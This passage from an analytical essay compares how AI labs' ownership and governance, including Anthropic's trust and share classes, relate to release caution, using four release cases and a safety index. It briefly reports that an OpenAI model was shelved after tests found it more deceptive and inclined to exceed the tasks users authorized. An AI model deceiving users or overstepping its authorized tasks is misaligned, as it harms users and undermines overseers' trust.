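| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
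| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. The founders, through a single share, decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Amazon and Google could not outvote them even if every public shareholder voted on the two companies' behalf. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

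The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no end date.

These rules protect caution only if the founders and trustees want to be cautious. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to governance but not to AI safety. Of its four current trustees, one runs a global health organization, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

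The trust has not always used its full power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in October 2026 the trust could choose four of the board's seven directors but had left one of those seats empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have stopped a release that Amodei and the other two supported.

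### Four release decisions

| Decision | Owner at the time | Signs of caution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google, in-house | Google said it had tested the model, but published no safety documentation at launch | Documentation about three weeks later; protest from 60 UK politicians |
| xAI lets users edit photos with Grok on X, December 2025 | xAI, which Musk controlled and which also owned X | Weak safeguards at launch; limits after public anger | Sexual images of real people; official investigations and lawsuits |
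| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, with Amazon and Google as minority investors | Access only for selected organizations | Defenders could look for software flaws before the public had the model |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, with Microsoft as a minority investor | Cancelled a planned release after its own tests | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

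OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Cancelling a planned release is among the strongest signs that a lab is cautious.

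But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and it would harm the lab's own customers first. OpenAI's decision is therefore weaker evidence of how it treats dangers to everyone else. The delay was also fairly short, because a replacement was ready about a month after the planned date.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so a public release could have helped criminals attack companies and hospitals that had never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic instead gave access to organizations that maintain or defend important software, so they could fix the flaws first. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) reported that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws, though it didn't attribute all of them to Mythos.

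The restriction also had commercial advantages. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first organizations with access, so these investors could use the model before the public could. A limited release also needs fewer chips, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. Anthropic still gave up revenue from everyone else, which is hard to explain if its investors were pushing it to launch as widely as possible.

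Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within days. It had not yet published a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's safety tests. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The first card appeared in mid-April, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

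Google released the model without waiting a few weeks to finish the document on its tests, despite its valuable brand and full ownership. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the tests while millions of people were already using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that Google tested it badly.

xAI did worse. At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexual images of women and, in some cases, of apparent children. xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and added further restrictions the following week. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general had opened investigations by then.

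At the time of the Grok scandal, xAI both built the model and ran the social network that spread the images. It answered to one famous owner, whose other companies shared his reputation. In those respects Grok resembled an in-house product, and no outside investor was using xAI to distance itself from the release. SpaceX bought xAI only in February 2026, after the scandal broke, so SpaceX's subsidiary structure can't have caused the release.

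xAI did have outside shareholders, however. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, it announced a $20 billion funding round with Nvidia and Cisco among the investors. They had probably agreed to invest before the scandal, but their names on the announcement suggest that they weren't very worried about sharing the blame.

These cases show that labs with arm's-length investors are not always less careful than developers with a single owner. OpenAI cancelled one release and Anthropic restricted another, while Google published its safety documentation late and xAI failed to prevent an obvious abuse. In its India test and Bing launch, Microsoft was also less cautious than OpenAI, the lab it had invested in.

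These four decisions can't show that separation makes labs more careful. They are all famous, and another four could give a different result. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which its directors learned about from Twitter, would count against the separately owned labs, and Google's refusal to release LaMDA would count in favour of in-house development. The comparison also leaves out any model that a large company quietly dropped.

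### Grading whole companies

A scorecard of a company's general practices depends less on which releases someone chooses to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a company questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very advanced AI, governance, and openness. Eight independent experts then graded each company.

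| Company | Ownership | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate, with large technology companies as investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Separate, with a large technology company as investor | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | In-house | C |
| xAI | Separate, controlled by Musk | D |
| Z.ai | Separate Chinese start-up | D |
| Meta | In-house | D |
| DeepSeek | Separate, funded by a Chinese hedge fund | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | In-house | D− |

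The two highest-graded labs have the best-known arm's-length investors. But three of the five labs with a D or worse are also separately owned. If a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a C 2, a D 1 and a D− 0.7, the five separately owned companies average 1.52 and the three in-house developers average 1.23.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. There are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, and in 14 of them the chosen three would average 1.23 or less. So even if ownership had no effect on the grades, the in-house developers would average this low or lower a quarter of the time. With so few companies, a moderate harmful effect of separation could also exist without showing up in the grades.

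The index also measures disclosure better than safety. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will get a poor grade, while one with an excellent published policy can still score well if it ignores that policy. The panel finished grading before three of the four release decisions in the earlier table. It didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so the index provides no comparison between the labs and the investors that might otherwise have built the same models.

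### What else differs between the labs

Founders' beliefs may matter more than ownership. Amodei had pressed OpenAI for safety commitments before he left to co-found Anthropic, while the founders of Character.AI left Google because they wanted to move faster. Both companies were separately funded start-ups but had opposite attitudes to caution, so comparing them mostly shows what their founders wanted.

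The funding structure may still have helped Anthropic's founders act on their beliefs. Amazon and Google accepted shares without votes, so neither could replace Amodei with someone less cautious. If Amazon had hired the same people to build Claude in-house, its executives would have chosen the release dates. Separation could therefore protect caution at a lab whose founders are more careful than its investors, but remove a restraint if the founders are less careful.

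Competition has changed the behaviour of companies whose ownership stayed the same. Google owned its AI unit outright in both 2021 and 2025. In 2021, when no rival had a popular chatbot, it refused to release LaMDA. By 2025 it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the safety documentation was ready. Anthropic's governance doesn't remove this pressure. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a refusal to slow down alone, on the grounds that measures to pace AI development would have to cover the whole industry. He also notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

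The law has also changed. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, its promise to report on safety tests was voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. If Google's documentation is now on time, the statute may be the reason, so differences between 2025 and 2026 releases may partly reflect the change in law.

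The largest labs also no longer fit the hypothesis, in which an investor gains by letting a little-known company with few assets take the risks. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is famous and sells to large businesses, so it has enough franchise value to have much the same reasons for caution as an in-house developer. Its decisions in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how a small lab with few assets would behave with the same investors.
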